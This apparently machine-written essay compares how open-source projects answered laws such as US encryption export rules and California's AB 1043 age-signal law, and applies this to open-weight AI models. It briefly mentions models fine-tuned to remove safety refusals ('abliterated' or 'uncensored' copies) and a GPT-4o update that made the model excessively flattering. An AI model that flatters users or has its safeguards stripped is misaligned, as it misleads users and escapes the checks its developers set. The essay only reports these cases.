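# How volunteer open-source projects respond to legal mandates, and what this predicts for open-weight AI models

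## Open-source projects, open-weight models and the people a law can reach

Open-source software is software whose licence lets anyone use, copy, change and redistribute it. Volunteers write a good deal of it, and it runs in phones, web servers, cars and government offices. Open-weight models are similar to open-source software. An open-weight model is a trained AI model that anyone can download and run, even if the developer keeps other details about it private.

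Since the 1990s, laws on encryption exports, age checks and online content have repeatedly applied to open-source software, often because legislators gave little thought to the volunteers behind it. Some projects complied, at least formally. Others ignored the law, moved abroad, shut out the country concerned or lobbied for an exception. Legislators are now placing duties on people who release or modify open-weight models, and the way open-source projects responded is one way to guess how those people will react. A mandate is a legal duty to do something, or to stop doing it, backed by a sanction. Its addressee is the person or body on whom the law places the duty. How well a mandate works depends heavily on who stands between the author and the user, and on what each of them can change.

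### One program's route to its users

curl, a program that transfers data over networks, is a convenient one to follow because it turns up nearly everywhere. The Swedish programmer Daniel Stenberg first released it in 1998. Anyone can write an improvement and propose it, which makes that person a contributor, but the change takes effect only if a maintainer accepts it. *ARMS* (2025), a paper on trust in software supply chains, describes the same arrangement for open-source components in general: a maintainer team develops each one, and outsiders add code with the team's approval. *Governance in Practice* (2026), a study of how projects define their roles, cites one whose maintainers call themselves the "ultimate authority" over its direction.

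Contributors can live anywhere and may use pseudonyms, but the maintainers of a well-known program are usually easy to find. There is often little money to collect from them, however. curl, for example, has no company of its own. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026) notes that maintenance is often unpaid and that funding, where it exists, comes from donations, crowdfunding, sponsorship, and public programmes such as Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency.

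The curl project keeps its code on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. GitHub can take a project offline or close an account, and it has lawyers to answer court orders, but it does not ordinarily edit anyone's code. Most people get curl instead through a distribution, a complete operating system that one project or company assembles from many open-source components. Debian, a volunteer-run distribution, can patch curl, leave out a feature or hold back a new version. An American non-profit, Software in the Public Interest, holds money on Debian's behalf. Red Hat, which IBM owns, and Canonical, the British company behind Ubuntu, also build and patch distributions, but with salaried staff and paying customers.

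Universities and internet providers then host mirrors, which are unchanged copies that spread the download load. Mirror operators are easy to identify but can do little except stop hosting. Debian signs its package lists cryptographically, so a user's computer rejects a file that a mirror has altered. The hardware seller comes next. Dell, for example, sells laptops with Ubuntu installed, so it decides what is on the disk at purchase. An authority can also reach Dell's offices, bank accounts and goods in transit. The user comes last and can replace any of the software, including parts that a mandate forced someone earlier in the chain to change.

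Each program depends on others, which have their own dependencies, so a legal duty on one maintainer can affect thousands of products whose makers have never heard of that person.

### Weights, fine-tuning and licences

A program consists of instructions that a programmer can read, while a model consists mostly of weights, which *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) defines as the numerical parameters that set how the model prioritises different aspects of its input. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the outputs are good, which takes a great deal of computing for a large model. The result is a file of about 54 gigabytes for a model with 27 billion weights at two bytes each. Quantization shrinks the file by storing each weight in fewer bits. At four bits, the same model fills 13.5 gigabytes, with some loss of accuracy. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study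 of what makes models popular, explains that people quantize models because the quantized versions are often smaller or faster, and may be easier to deploy and share.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples, which changes its behaviour at a small fraction of the original cost. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical notes. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training by accident, while *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

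A licence is the copyright holder's permission to use a work, with conditions. The standard open-source licences cover copying and redistribution but do not restrict what the work is used for. Some model licences do. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) describes Meta's licence for its Llama models as commercially permissive, but with an acceptable-use policy and a requirement to credit Meta. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that models with an acceptable-use policy accounted for only 9.7% of downloads in 2025, while models with no documented licence accounted for 31.2%.

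"Open-weight" is also a weaker claim than "open-source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the open-source definition, requires an open-source AI model to come with detailed information about its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it checked met this requirement.

### One model's route to its users

An open-weight model begins with a developer that can pay for training, usually a company that can be identified and located. Alibaba, a Chinese technology group, has released more than 460 Qwen models (Fortune, 2026). The developer uploads the weights to a model hub, a website that hosts models for download. The largest hub is Hugging Face, an American company, and others include ModelScope and Civitai. Huang (2026) wrote in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that Hugging Face had more than 18 million users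 and 3 million models, and announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion. A hub can remove a model or require people to accept conditions before downloading it, but it does not normally change the weights.

After that, many other people and groups copy and modify the file. In late October 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* page listed DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with 117,000 downloads. A quantized version from ISTA-DASLab, a research group in Austria, had 1.38 million. A third account, orcarouter, offered an "abliterated" copy, hobbyists' term for a model altered to stop refusing requests, which had 27,100. Automated downloads inflate these counts, but the size of the gap suggests that anyone who wanted to influence the version most people were downloading would have had to contact the Austrian group rather than DeepSeek.

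Converters like the Austrian group now account for a large share of downloads. Longpre and colleagues analyzed Hugging Face's logs from June 2020 to August 2025, counting at most one download per user per day. Three accounts that mainly repackage other people's models (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) took over 22% of downloads in the final year. Over the whole period, companies' share of downloads fell from about 70% to 37%, while unaffiliated users' share rose from 17% to 39%. An unaffiliated user may still be traceable, and downloads are only a proxy for use. Even so, a law written for companies that train models would miss a large part of what people download.

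Fine-tuners are even more numerous. By the summer of 2026, Hugging Face had counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day, according to a report quoted by Constellation Research. By late November the figure had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). Fortune reported in August that Alibaba counted over 300,000, presumably using a looser definition. No regulator could review by hand the roughly 200 new models a day from the Qwen family alone.

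Open models also cross borders in both directions. According to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an account of the same summer report by the Chinese business site 华尔街见闻, most American open models above 100 billion parameters from the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones.

Some users pay a hosting company to run the model on its own machines. The company knows its customers, can filter the model's output and can cut someone off. Others download the model and run it themselves, with nobody monitoring what they do. The median model that people downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters, by Longpre and colleagues' count, which is small enough for an ordinary laptop. Hubs seldom know much about these users either, because models that required people to accept conditions or share information before downloading accounted for only about 3.6% of downloads.

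### What a mandate needs in order to work

Authorities can enforce a law only if they can identify a person or organization it applies to, that party controls what the law regulates, and they can apply a sanction, which generally requires assets, customers or a person within their reach. Any one of these conditions can be missing while the others hold.

The person who uploads an open-weight model can be hard to identify. Hugging Face's October list included an "uncensored" and quantized version of one of Alibaba's image models, with 2.18 million downloads. The listing identified the uploader only by an account handle. A court could order Hugging Face to hand over what it knows about the uploader, but that might be only an email address.

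OpenAI is identifiable and solvent, but it does not control the copies of its gpt-oss-120b model that others have downloaded. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made its closed model GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b because it had published the weights. Casper and colleagues draw this contrast and note that gpt-oss-120b was being downloaded over 3 million times a month. An order to withdraw the model could bind OpenAI without removing any of the existing copies.

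Özcan and colleagues use Meta's Llama licence, which forbids military use, as an example of a rule with no workable sanction. Chinese military researchers allegedly used Llama models anyway, and Meta had no practical way to punish them. The comparison with law is only an analogy because a licence is a private rule, but a government would have much the same difficulty fining a volunteer who lives abroad and owns nothing in the country.

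Intermediaries, the businesses that others depend on to distribute (hosts, cloud providers, app stores, payment processors), come closest to meeting all three conditions. A hub worth $12.93 billion has an address, a great deal to lose and control over its own listings, which makes it a tempting place to put a legal duty. Downloads are also concentrated. According to 华尔街见闻, 1.5% of the models on Hugging Face, or about 44,000, account for 99.2% of downloads, so a hub that policed only those would cover almost all ordinary use. That is probably enough if the concern is what millions of people see every day. But if one person could use a model to help make a weapon, an obscure file with a dozen downloads matters as much as a famous one. The hub also controls only its own copy of any model.

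### Six responses, and the difference between exit and voice

Projects and distributors that face a mandate have six main ways to respond, and a single project may use several at once.

- Formal compliance: doing the least that the text of the law requires, whether or not this serves its purpose.
- Refusal: continuing to distribute in or into the jurisdiction while declining to meet the mandate.
- Exclusion: shutting out users in the jurisdiction, by blocking their network addresses or through licence terms.
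- Relocation: moving developers, servers or a legal entity to a country where the mandate does not apply, which critics call jurisdiction shopping.
- Copying and forking: putting up an unchanged mirror elsewhere, or starting a fork, a separately maintained version that begins from a copy of the code.
- Bargaining for an exemption: persuading lawmakers to add wording that takes a class of persons or products out of the mandate.

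The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) offers a useful way to sort these responses. People who are unhappy with a firm or an organisation can leave it, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Relocation and exclusion are both exits from a jurisdiction, since the project either moves out or shuts out the users there. Bargaining is voice. Refusal counts as voice only when it is public and aims to change the law, and much refusal is silent. Formal compliance fits neither category very well. Forking is a different kind of exit, because the people who fork are often leaving the project itself over how its maintainers responded to a law.

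Hirschman also argued that easy exit weakens voice, because the members most inclined to complain are often the first to leave. A software project can leave much more easily than a steelworks can, so volunteers would probably leave, or shut users out, before they lobbied. But a credible threat to leave can also make legislators listen, as Hirschman acknowledged.

Much depends on who the "volunteers" are, and many of them work for companies. Stenberg joined wolfSSL, a company that sells support for curl, in 2019. Most changes to the Linux kernel, the core of every Linux distribution, come from people whose employers pay them to write it. Model hubs are similar. The summer report that Constellation Research quotes calls Unsloth, the third-largest source of derivatives, a "community account", but Unsloth is a start-up with investors. Another account, lmstudio-community, shares its name with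 a company's product. By contrast, participants at the workshop behind *Accountability in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2026) were still asking how to make a career of open-source maintenance.

A company with customers in a large market has strong reasons to comply with its laws or bargain over them, and it employs people who know how to do both. A volunteer maintainer has no sales to protect, so refusing is easy while enforcement seems unlikely. But the maintainer also has no legal department and could be ruined by a modest fine. If enforcement starts to seem likely, blocking the whole country may look sensible, even when a lawyer would have advised that the law did not apply.

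## Moving work abroad: encryption software under US export rules

Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government restricted its export for most of the 1990s, and volunteer projects responded by having the work done in other countries. Sometimes a developer crossed a border, but more often a project put certain files on a foreign server or stopped accepting code from Americans.

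Until late 1996, US law classed encryption software as a munition, and anyone who wanted to export it needed a licence from the State Department. *Exploring Cryptographic Software in Debian's Main Archive* (Thomsen, 2001), a memo by the American lawyer who later advised Debian, reports that officials turned down most applications for strong encryption. They wanted to keep reading the messages of foreign militaries, terrorists and drug traffickers. President Clinton then transferred responsibility for civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Export Administration licensed it under the Export Administration Regulations.

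Under the Commerce Department's rules, "export" included putting encryption software on any website or file server that people abroad could reach, unless the publisher took adequate precautions to keep them out. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), officials had 90 days to decide on a licence application, with no time limit if they referred it to the President, and no court could review a refusal. For a volunteer with a public download page, these rules came close to a ban. Arthur, writing in The Independent, put the maximum penalty for unlicensed export at 51 months in jail.

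### PGP and the exception for print

Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an encryption program by the American programmer Philip Zimmermann, appeared on the discussion network Usenet in June 1991. Zimmermann denied having put it on the internet, but federal prosecutors investigated him for three years. They dropped the case in January 1996 and declined to explain why, according to the IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). One prosecutor, William Keane, warned against concluding that "the Internet is now free for export", according to a mailing list post by McCullagh (1996). The case showed volunteers that they might be investigated for years over a program posted online, but it did not settle whether posting one was a crime.

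The government did not restrict source code (the text that a programmer writes) when it was printed on paper. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, and in *Reconstructing PGP 2.6.1 Sourcecode by Scanning and OCR'ing the MIT-Press Book* (1995), a mathematician at the University of Bremen explored turning it back into a working program. Two years later, activists worked on a much larger scale with version 5, buying the source code in 12 volumes, taking the 6,000 pages to Norway and scanning them, as The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* recounts. Someone had already put the American download on a Dutch server, presumably illegally, so the scanning did little to make PGP more available, but it gave people outside the United States a copy they could use and build on without worrying about whether it had been exported legally.

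### Who or what moved

Debian moved only files abroad. Its main server was in the United States, so from 1997 it kept encryption programs in a separate archive called "non-US", first in Dresden and later in the Netherlands, according to the Debian Wiki's *The non-US archive*. Dutch developers could use the archive without legal trouble. Americans could download from it freely, since the law did not restrict imports, but uploading a program to it counted as exporting. Debian told Thomsen that it did nothing to stop developers in the United States from uploading, and Thomsen replied that US law still applied to anyone who did.

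OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, did not have to move because its founder, Theo de Raadt, lived in Calgary. The Canadian programmer Henry Spencer explained on the Linux kernel mailing list that Canada's export rules were much like the American ones, but with a blanket exemption for "public domain" software that also covered freely available copyrighted code. The exemption made Canada attractive, but according to Warfield (2000), another participant on the list, a treaty between the two countries applied US law to any program containing American code, so nobody could re-export it from Canada. Johnson (1996), however, had read a notice on OpenBSD's website to mean that American encryption code could go to Canada and then anywhere else.

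OpenBSD responded to the export rules by advertising for "non-American" cryptographers, and said it did not wish to break the laws of any country. One of its developers, Niels Provos, a German studying in Michigan, temporarily crossed the border to Windsor, Ontario, and used a computer lab there to submit code for OpenSSH, a program for logging in securely to remote computers. Linux Today's *How SSH was freed* describes Provos as the exception, since most of OpenBSD's encryption developers already lived outside the United States. Americans could still work on the rest of OpenSSH. As late as December 2001, one of them, Ben (2001), wrote that the US contributors "don't touch the encryption aspects".

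GnuPG, a free replacement for PGP, was an even simpler case. Werner Koch began writing it in Germany in 1997, so neither he nor the server had to move to avoid US export rules.

The Linux kernel had the opposite problem because its maintainer, Linus Torvalds, was moving to the United States. In October 1996, when he was about to leave Finland for California, a contributor asked whether someone would maintain the kernel outside the United States or whether encryption would come as separate patches. The answer was separate patches, which are files of changes that users apply to the source code themselves before building the program. That is far more work than most people will do to get encryption.

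One large set of patches came from FreeS/WAN, which added IPsec, a standard for encrypting internet traffic between computers. Its founder, John Gilmore, was American, but the project did most of its development in Canada and refused all code from US citizens or residents. FreeS/WAN's *Cryptography Export Restrictions* extended this ban to small bug fixes. Americans could report bugs on the public mailing list, which the project considered protected speech. The same page warned American readers that "your brain is considered US territory no matter where it is physically located". US law also restricted technical help to foreign encryption projects, so an American who travelled to Windsor, as Provos did, might still have been subject to the rules.

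### What the courts decided about code as speech

While these projects worked around the rules, two American professors challenged the rules in court. Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish the source code, or even an English description of it, and he sued in 1995. Peter Junger, who taught law in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a course website. Officials told him that a printed textbook chapter containing such code could be exported but that an electronic version might need a licence.

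Bernstein won in the district court and then, in May 1999, by two votes to one in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence before publication was therefore a prior restraint, a form of censorship that the First Amendment allows only with strict safeguards. The export rules had almost none of these safeguards. They gave officials unlimited discretion, with no firm deadline and no judicial review.

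The judges said they were not holding that all software is expressive, and they gave no opinion on object code, the machine-readable form that a computer runs. Whether a model's weights resemble source code or object code is a separate dispute. The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, thought that even source code was mainly a tool for building an encryption machine, because most people who download it want to encrypt something and have no interest in the author's ideas. That is hard to deny, but people also read many instruction manuals only to get a task done.

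Bernstein's victory lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case with a larger panel and withdrew the opinion (*Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, 1999). The government changed the rules before the rehearing, and the case went back to the district court, where a government lawyer promised not to enforce several parts of the new rules. The judge dismissed the case without deciding whether the rules were constitutional. Bernstein promised to return to court if officials changed their minds (*Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, 2003).

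Junger lost in the district court, but his appeal produced the ruling that survived. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio and neighbouring states, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The judges added that national security can outweigh that protection if the government shows that the harm is real and that the restriction would reduce it. The export rules had just changed, so the judges sent the case back to the district court without deciding whether the rules passed this test.

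In a December 2001 message that appears in *FreeSWAN & US export controls* (Reinhold, 2001), Gilmore complained that the government had avoided any binding precedent and could reverse its policy the next day. Another subscriber objected that several courts had by then treated source code as speech. Both had a point, since a future challenger could build on *Junger*, but no appeals court ruling that struck down the controls remained in force.

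### Section 740.13(e)

US export rules became much easier for volunteers to follow in January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revised U.S. Encryption Export Control Regulations* (2000) added section 740.13(e), which let anyone export publicly available encryption source code without a review. Exporters had to give the government written notice of the code's internet address, or a copy of the code, by the time of export. They could do this by email, and the bureau estimated that it would take five minutes. The code also had to be free of any agreement to pay a royalty on products that others developed from it, but an ordinary copyright licence did not count as such an agreement.

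Exporters still could not knowingly send the code to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan or Syria. The bureau specified that posting code where anyone could download it did not amount to "knowledge" of a forbidden export, so only a direct, knowing transfer would create liability. Bernstein's lawyers asked about this rule because people in those countries were known to read his web page. A Commerce Department official replied, in a letter quoted by the Debian developer Branden Robinson (2000), that Bernstein had no duty to monitor or screen visitors.

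The January exception did not cover compiled programs (object code), which was awkward for distributions because most of their users never compile anything. An amendment that October extended the exception to object code, provided that the source code qualified and the program was free apart from reasonable copying charges (Federal Register, 2000).

Writing as the new rules came out, Gilmore (2000) objected that no government could require a book's author to report its publication, and worried that every mirror might have to send its own notice. FreeS/WAN kept its ban on American code for at least two more years. Spencer, who worked on the project, pointed out that Congress had recently tightened the rules on satellite exports after a more relaxed period. If the same happened to encryption, removing all American code from FreeS/WAN would be extremely difficult.

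### Debian brings its encryption back

Debian also waited, because its volunteers found the new regulations confusing and wanted a lawyer's opinion first. They obtained one in July 2001 with help from Hewlett-Packard. Sam Hartman, a Debian developer, wrote the questions, which covered practical matters such as what happens when an automated machine compiles a program hours after someone uploads the source, and whether a shop may sell Debian on CDs.

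Thomsen's answers were mostly reassuring. One notice would cover the existing archive and all future updates to the programs in it, and Debian would need another only when it added a new program with encryption. People of any nationality could send the notices, and software could send them automatically. Mirrors did not need to send their own notices. Shops could charge for copying and support, although a company that built the software into a commercial product would need to go through the ordinary review.

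Thomsen was more cautious about the embargoed countries than the rule required. The memo recommended checking each visitor's network address and blocking downloads from those countries, mainly to help Debian defend itself if anyone sued. An official mirror in an embargoed country would need a licence. Troup (2002) passed the advice on to mirror operators in *Crypto software to be included into main Debian distribution*, but said only that they "may wish to consider" blocking as a show of good faith.

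Debian then rebuilt its upload system around the notices, as *Cryptographic software in main archive* (Towns, 2002) describes. A new program went into a hidden queue that only the archive's administrators could read, so that nobody could export it by accident. After they approved it, the system immediately emailed the notification and only then made the program public. The National Security Agency wanted its copy on paper, so Debian printed those letters and mailed them in weekly batches. The template letter, signed by Ben Collins, warned that later updates "may add or enhance cryptographic functionality", so Debian didn't have to write again for each update.

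In March 2002, OpenSSH, GnuPG and the OpenSSL encryption library became the first programs to enter the main archive under this system. For the release due that summer, Debian accepted only software that was already in the non-US archive. Its standard version of Postfix, a mail server, therefore shipped without encryption, and users who wanted encryption had to choose a second version. The non-US archive ended with the June 2005 release. Less than two weeks earlier, it still held 29 packages, five of which could not be moved.

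Most projects no longer need these arrangements. The export bureau, since renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security, eliminated the notice for most public source code in its *Export Administration Regulations* (2021). Under the bureau's current *§ 742.15 Encryption items*, publicly available source code is outside the export regulations if it uses standard cryptography. A project must still send an email if it uses "non-standard" cryptography, which generally means methods that nobody has published and no recognised standards body has approved. If the code is on the internet, the project must send another email when the address changes, but not for each update.

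Free compiled programs are also exempt when their source code qualifies. A company that puts open-source encryption into its own product does not get this exemption and has to assess the product as a whole, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption items NOT Subject to the EAR*. That page still refers to an email notice for public source code in general, but the regulation, which is binding, requires notice in fewer cases.

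### Evasion, or compliance by other people?

The projects put strong encryption in foreign hands, which the controls existed to prevent, but they did not do it by evading the law. The law forbade exports from the United States, re-exports of American code, and certain kinds of help from Americans. It did not forbid foreigners to have encryption, so a Canadian could legally write encryption software in Calgary. OpenBSD and FreeS/WAN took considerable trouble to comply, and FreeS/WAN turned away unpaid help to do so.

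Debian's position was weaker. A developer in Texas who uploaded encryption software to a server in the Netherlands broke the law just as much as one who published it at home. The foreign server may have made such uploads harder for the authorities to notice. If so, that part of the arrangement was evasion by individuals, which the project knew was possible and did not try to prevent. At the other extreme, the people who scanned the printed PGP source code followed the law to the letter and made it look absurd, which was part of their aim.

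Who wrote the code and who sent it mattered much more than where the server was. Moving a file abroad is less likely to escape a law that applies to people and goods across borders than one that applies only to servers inside the country.

### Did relocation defeat the controls?

Moving the work abroad succeeded by one measure, because a determined person outside the United States could get strong encryption throughout the late 1990s. OpenBSD had included IPsec since 1997 and sent it to anyone who asked. FreeS/WAN's volunteers argued that even a change in Canadian law would not stop the project, because people in many countries already had the source code and would continue the work.

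The controls worked much better on most people, who are less determined and use whatever software their computer comes with. According to a mailing-list comparison from October 1996, NetBSD, a sister project of OpenBSD, did not supply its encryption outside the United States at all. FreeBSD did, through a site in South Africa, but with looser integration. Until 2002, Debian users had to know about a second archive to get encryption software. IPsec stayed out of the main Linux kernel for years. FreeS/WAN's ban on Americans also became an obstacle, because Torvalds would not accept code with political restrictions attached, according to Packt's *The history of Openswan*. Kernel developers eventually wrote a separate version of IPsec, which reached most users with Linux 2.6 at the end of 2003.

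The export rules had longer-lasting effects on commercial software. American companies had built deliberately weak "export-grade" encryption into products for foreign customers. In 2015, researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK that made modern browsers use this weak encryption. The attack worked because many web servers still supported the old ciphers fifteen years after the companies had any reason to offer them.

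The export rules were not the only cause of the delay. A US patent on RSA, a widely used encryption method, lasted until September 2000 and kept some software out of American distributions. Debian made its first uploads more than two years after the new rule, while other free software groups moved sooner. FreeS/WAN's policy after 2000 was a choice, and a subscriber called Dima complained on a cryptography list that the project was keeping encryption away from people "without the government's help". Dima also doubted that a change in US law could erase a program like GnuPG from the internet just because Americans had contributed to it. That seems right about existing copies, but Spencer worried about whether the project could lawfully keep developing and distributing its code, and existing copies would not have solved that problem.

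Once development moved abroad, the export controls could no longer keep encryption from a careful adversary, though they remained fairly effective at keeping it from everyone else. This was nearly the opposite of what the government said it wanted. The outcome was less clearly a failure for an intelligence agency that collects ordinary traffic in bulk, since most of that traffic remained unencrypted.

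### Why the government gave way

The people involved gave different explanations for the change. Towns thought officials had accepted that encryption was already available abroad. The FreeS/WAN project saw the change as an attempt to escape the Bernstein case. Thomsen credited lobbying by industry and public interest groups.

Foreign availability alone was probably not enough to change the rules. PGP had circulated abroad since 1991 and OpenBSD had shipped encryption since 1996, and the government had tolerated both for years. Availability mattered more once American companies could say they were losing sales to foreign competitors. Business pressure explains the bulk of the January 2000 rule well, since that part concerned commercial products and the bureau promised in the rule to protect American exporters if the European Union freed its own trade in encryption.

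Foreign availability does not explain so well why the government also freed source code that nobody was selling. The litigation explains it better. The White House announced its new policy in September 1999, four months after Bernstein's victory in the Ninth Circuit. The rule that followed removed advance review for source code, which the judges had called expressive, but not for object code, on which they had expressed no opinion. If foreign availability had been the main concern, the government would have had little reason to treat the two differently, since compiled programs were just as easy to find abroad. This evidence is only circumstantial. The bureau said it was taking account of the "open source" approach to development, and the omission of object code, which it corrected in October, may have been an oversight.

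Moving work abroad contributed to the outcome mostly indirectly, by supplying the foreign software that made the companies' argument credible. The volunteers who moved their work had little bargaining power of their own.

### RISC-V's move to Switzerland

More recently, the foundation that maintains RISC-V moved from the United States to Switzerland. RISC-V is an open standard for the basic instructions that a processor carries out, and anyone can design a chip around it without paying for a licence. It began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2010, and the foundation was incorporated in Delaware. In May 2019, the United States restricted exports to the Chinese company Huawei. The foundation announced its move that November and completed it in 2020 as RISC-V International. Its chief executive, Calista Redmond, said that members outside the United States worried about political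 disruption.

RISC-V moved its legal entity to Switzerland, whereas OpenBSD and FreeS/WAN had relied on their programmers' residence and citizenship. The move makes it harder for the US government to give the organisation orders, for example to stop working with its Chinese members. American companies and engineers who contribute to the standard remain under US law wherever the organisation is based. In 2023, members of Congress from both parties urged the Biden administration to restrict such work where it might benefit China. FreeS/WAN had avoided this exposure by refusing American help, but RISC-V could hardly do the same because its members include major American chip companies.

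## Complying in form or refusing: Linux distributions and age-signal laws

Age-signal laws require programmers to add code, whereas the US export rules forbade them to send certain code abroad. Keeping a few files on a Dutch server therefore doesn't help with the age-signal laws. California's AB 1043, the Digital Age Assurance Act, started the argument among Linux developers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. From then on, operating system makers must ask for the user's age and pass an age range to apps.

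### What AB 1043 requires

As first enacted, the California Legislature's *AB-1043 Age verification signals* (2025) defines an operating system provider as anyone who "develops, licenses, or controls the operating system software" on a computer, mobile device or other general-purpose device. The definition has no size or revenue threshold and no exception for people who give their software away. Projects such as Debian and Fedora therefore seemed to be "on the hook just as much as Apple or Microsoft", according to LWN's *California's Digital Age Assurance Act and Linux distributions*.

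When someone sets up an account, the provider must require the account holder, normally an adult user or a child's parent, to enter the birth date or age of the device's main user. If an app then requests that user's age, the system must return one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, and 18 or over. It must send no more information than the law requires. For devices set up before 2027, the provider has until 1 July 2027 to offer a way to enter an age.

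The law also requires app developers, meaning anyone who "owns, maintains, or controls" an application, to request the bracket when a user downloads and launches it. Read literally, that includes the developers of curl, a file-transfer program. Once developers receive the bracket, the law treats them as knowing the user's age range, even if they deliberately ignore it. This is the main purpose of the scheme, because some privacy laws give children extra protection only when a company knows it is dealing with a child.

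A violation can cost up to $2,500 per affected child if it is negligent and up to $7,500 if it is intentional. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for these penalties. If a small distribution had 5,000 installations in California and a child were the main user of one in every hundred, 50 children would be affected, and the maximum penalty would be $125,000 for negligence or $375,000 for intent. The caps apply to each violation, so both totals would double if a court counted the missing age question and the missing signal separately.

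A court could also award far less than the maximum. The state would have to show how many children were affected, which is hard when a distribution does not count its users, and computers that only adults use would not count toward the total. But if a project has no company or foundation behind it, the defendants would probably be its maintainers, and few volunteers could comfortably pay $125,000.

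The Act protects providers who make a good-faith effort from liability for a wrong signal, so a distribution would not have to pay if a user lied about their age. This protection does not cover a project that never asks for the user's age.

### Attestation, verification and the case for a signal

Age verification means checking someone's age against evidence, such as an identity document or a face scan, while age attestation means asking for their age and accepting the answer. AB 1043 has "age verification" in its title but requires only attestation. The IEEE Standards Association notes in *California's Online Age Verification Bill* that AB 1043 does not mandate identity uploads or biometric scans. OSnews reported on a bill in the US Congress that would go further by requiring operating systems to verify users' ages, and would apparently give developers a user's specific age.

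The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection makes the best case for AB 1043 in *AB 1856* (2026), its analysis of a follow-up bill. Online services have generally presumed that every user is an adult, and every method of checking age has drawbacks. Ticking a box proves very little. Identity checks can mean sending documents to dozens of platforms, and many teenagers have no documents to send. Estimating age from someone's face or behaviour takes a great deal of data and is least reliable near the legal age limits.

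Under AB 1043, a parent states a child's age once, each app receives only an age bracket, and the company behind the app can no longer claim not to know the child's age range. Large technology firms supported the bill, according to Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety*, and the advocacy group Common Sense Media welcomed the signing in its 2025 statement *In Victory for Kids and Families, Newsom Signs Online Safety Protections*.

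This argument is reasonable for a phone that a parent sets up for a child, especially if the child's favourite app belongs to a company that prefers not to know its users' ages. It is weaker for a Linux desktop, where most programs work the same way for children and adults, and whoever installs the system can change any part of it. The committee also conceded that a minor can easily lie when a website asks for a birth date. AB 1043 relies on much the same question, although a parent is more likely to answer it.

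### From a birth date to a bracket

By the spring of 2026, Linux developers had a rough technical answer to the age-signal laws. Much of it came from Dylan Taylor, an unpaid contributor who described the work in *My First Contribution to systemd*. Systemd is a collection of programs that starts and manages services on most Linux distributions. One component stores user account records, with optional fields for a real name, an email address and a location. Systemd's maintainers accepted Taylor's proposed change, pull request 40954, which added an optional birthDate field to these records.

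The field holds a full date and is empty by default. Systemd accepts almost any value, including 1 January 1900, and only someone with administrator rights can change the field. The pull request cited the laws of California, Colorado and Brazil as the reason for adding it. It also explained that a birth year would not be enough, because an age based on the year alone can be off by almost twelve months, so the system might treat a 17-year-old as an adult. strcat quotes this explanation in *Alterscheck Teil..X*.

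The field has no effect unless an installer collects the date and other software converts it into an age bracket. Taylor proposed adding prompts for the date to installers, including archinstall, the guided installer for Arch Linux. Another developer, David Edmundson, proposed adding the conversion to xdg-desktop-portal, through which desktop apps request access to files, cameras and other parts of the system. With all three parts in place, a person would type a date during installation, systemd would store it, and an app that queried the portal would receive a bracket such as "18+" but not the date.

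Opponents asked systemd to remove the field. Lennart Poettering, its lead developer, refused, saying that systemd "enforces zero policy" and lets distributions decide whether to use the field. Because systemd enforces nothing, the field alone does not satisfy AB 1043. A distribution must also require an answer at account setup and supply the signal, and each app's developer must request it. When Ageless Linux, a protest project, surveyed operating systems that spring, no Linux distribution had implemented a way to comply. MidnightBSD, a small non-Linux system, had already done so, although it had also announced a ban on desktop users in California.

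### What Ubuntu and Fedora developers discussed

Aaron Rainbolt had suggested a different design on Ubuntu's mailing list in March. Rainbolt works on Kicksecure and Whonix, two privacy-focused, Debian-based distributions whose developers did not want to block everyone in California and Colorado. Rainbolt's *On the unfortunate need for an "age verification" API* (2026) proposed a common interface that each distribution could implement in its own way. One command would set an age, another would set a birth date, and a third would return a number from 1 to 4 for the age bracket, or an error if nobody had entered an age.

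The main advantage was that distributions could store different data. Whonix exists to keep its users anonymous, and Rainbolt considered it unacceptable to store an exact birth date anywhere on the system, even encrypted, because malicious software could use it to help identify someone. Kicksecure would almost certainly store only the age bracket and leave users to update it as they aged. That would not suit a school with thousands of accounts, where pupils often change brackets. Aigars Mahinovs, who raised the example of Debian's edition for schools, wanted the system to store birth dates and work out the brackets itself.

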